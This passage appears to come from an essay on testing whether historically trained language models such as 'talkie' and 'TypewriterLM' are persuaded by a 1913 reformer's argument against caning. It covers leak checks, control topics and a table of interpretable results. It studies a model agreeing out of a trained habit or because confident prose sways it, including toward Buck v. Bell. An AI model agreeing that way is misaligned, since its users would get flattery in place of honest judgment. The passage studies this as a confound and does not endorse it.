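Before testing persistence, the tester should check that the argument is really new to the model. An early version of talkie could name the US president of 1936, and the released one knows some details of the Second World War. Luo and colleagues look for leaks of this kind by measuring how surprising a model finds a text, in bits per byte:

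$$\text{BPB} = \frac{-\ln p(\text{text})}{\ln 2 \times \text{length in bytes}}.$$

If the reformer's published words surprise the model much less than a careful paraphrase of them, it has probably seen them before.

Talkie's chat training could also make it agree with the reformer as a 2026 assistant would. Levine and colleagues used a modern Claude model to grade its replies and another to produce practice conversations, and they acknowledge that this shapes its behavior in ways that don't belong to its period. TypewriterLM has less of this problem because its training replies use almost no words beyond those in the historical passages they came from, although modern models helped write and select the questions. It can read only 8,192 tokens at once, which leaves room for about 50 short trivia exchanges after a 400-token argument.

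Even a leak-free model's training data will include some dissent. The Humanitarian League, founded in London in 1891, campaigned against corporal punishment and blood sports. The reformer's text might simply prompt the model to write like a member of the League. Asking the model about fox hunting is a way to check this, because the League opposed it and the argument about clerks has no bearing on it.

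| Result | What it would support | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| It agrees right after reading | The text moved its answer away from its usual one | Whether the reasons did this, or a trained habit of agreeing |
| It still agrees after 40 trivia exchanges | Added text doesn't undo the change | Whether it is repeating its earlier answer |
| It approves of caning again in an empty session | The chat left the weights alone | Whether the argument had convinced it |
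| It agrees in a new session given only the conclusion | An assertion is enough to move it | Whether the reasons would also move it on their own |
| It turns against flogging apprentices but not against fox hunting | It applies the reformer's reason to a new case | Whether it would do so with the argument out of view |
| It ignores an appeal to tradition but gives ground to a serious objection | Its answer depends on the quality of the reasons | Whether it holds a moral view or predicts how such debates go |
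| It drafts school rules that leave out the cane | The change reaches its work | Whether the next session's rules would leave it out too |

If every result favored the reformer, an interpretationist could fairly conclude that this instance of the model opposed caning for as long as the conversation lasted. Someone who assigns beliefs to the base model would conclude that its moral views hadn't changed. Neither could conclude that people in 1913 would have changed their minds, because, as Yakura and colleagues caution, talking to such a model doesn't establish what people of its time believed.

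A tester who shares the reformer's view will also be tempted to mistake the model's agreement for moral insight. She can check whether it is by giving the same model a later argument for something she rejects, such as the US Supreme Court's short and very confident opinion in *Buck v. Bell* (1927), which upheld the compulsory sterilization of people the state considered unfit. If the model from 1913 agrees with the court as readily as with the reformer, its agreement about caning is evidence of how easily confident prose sways it.
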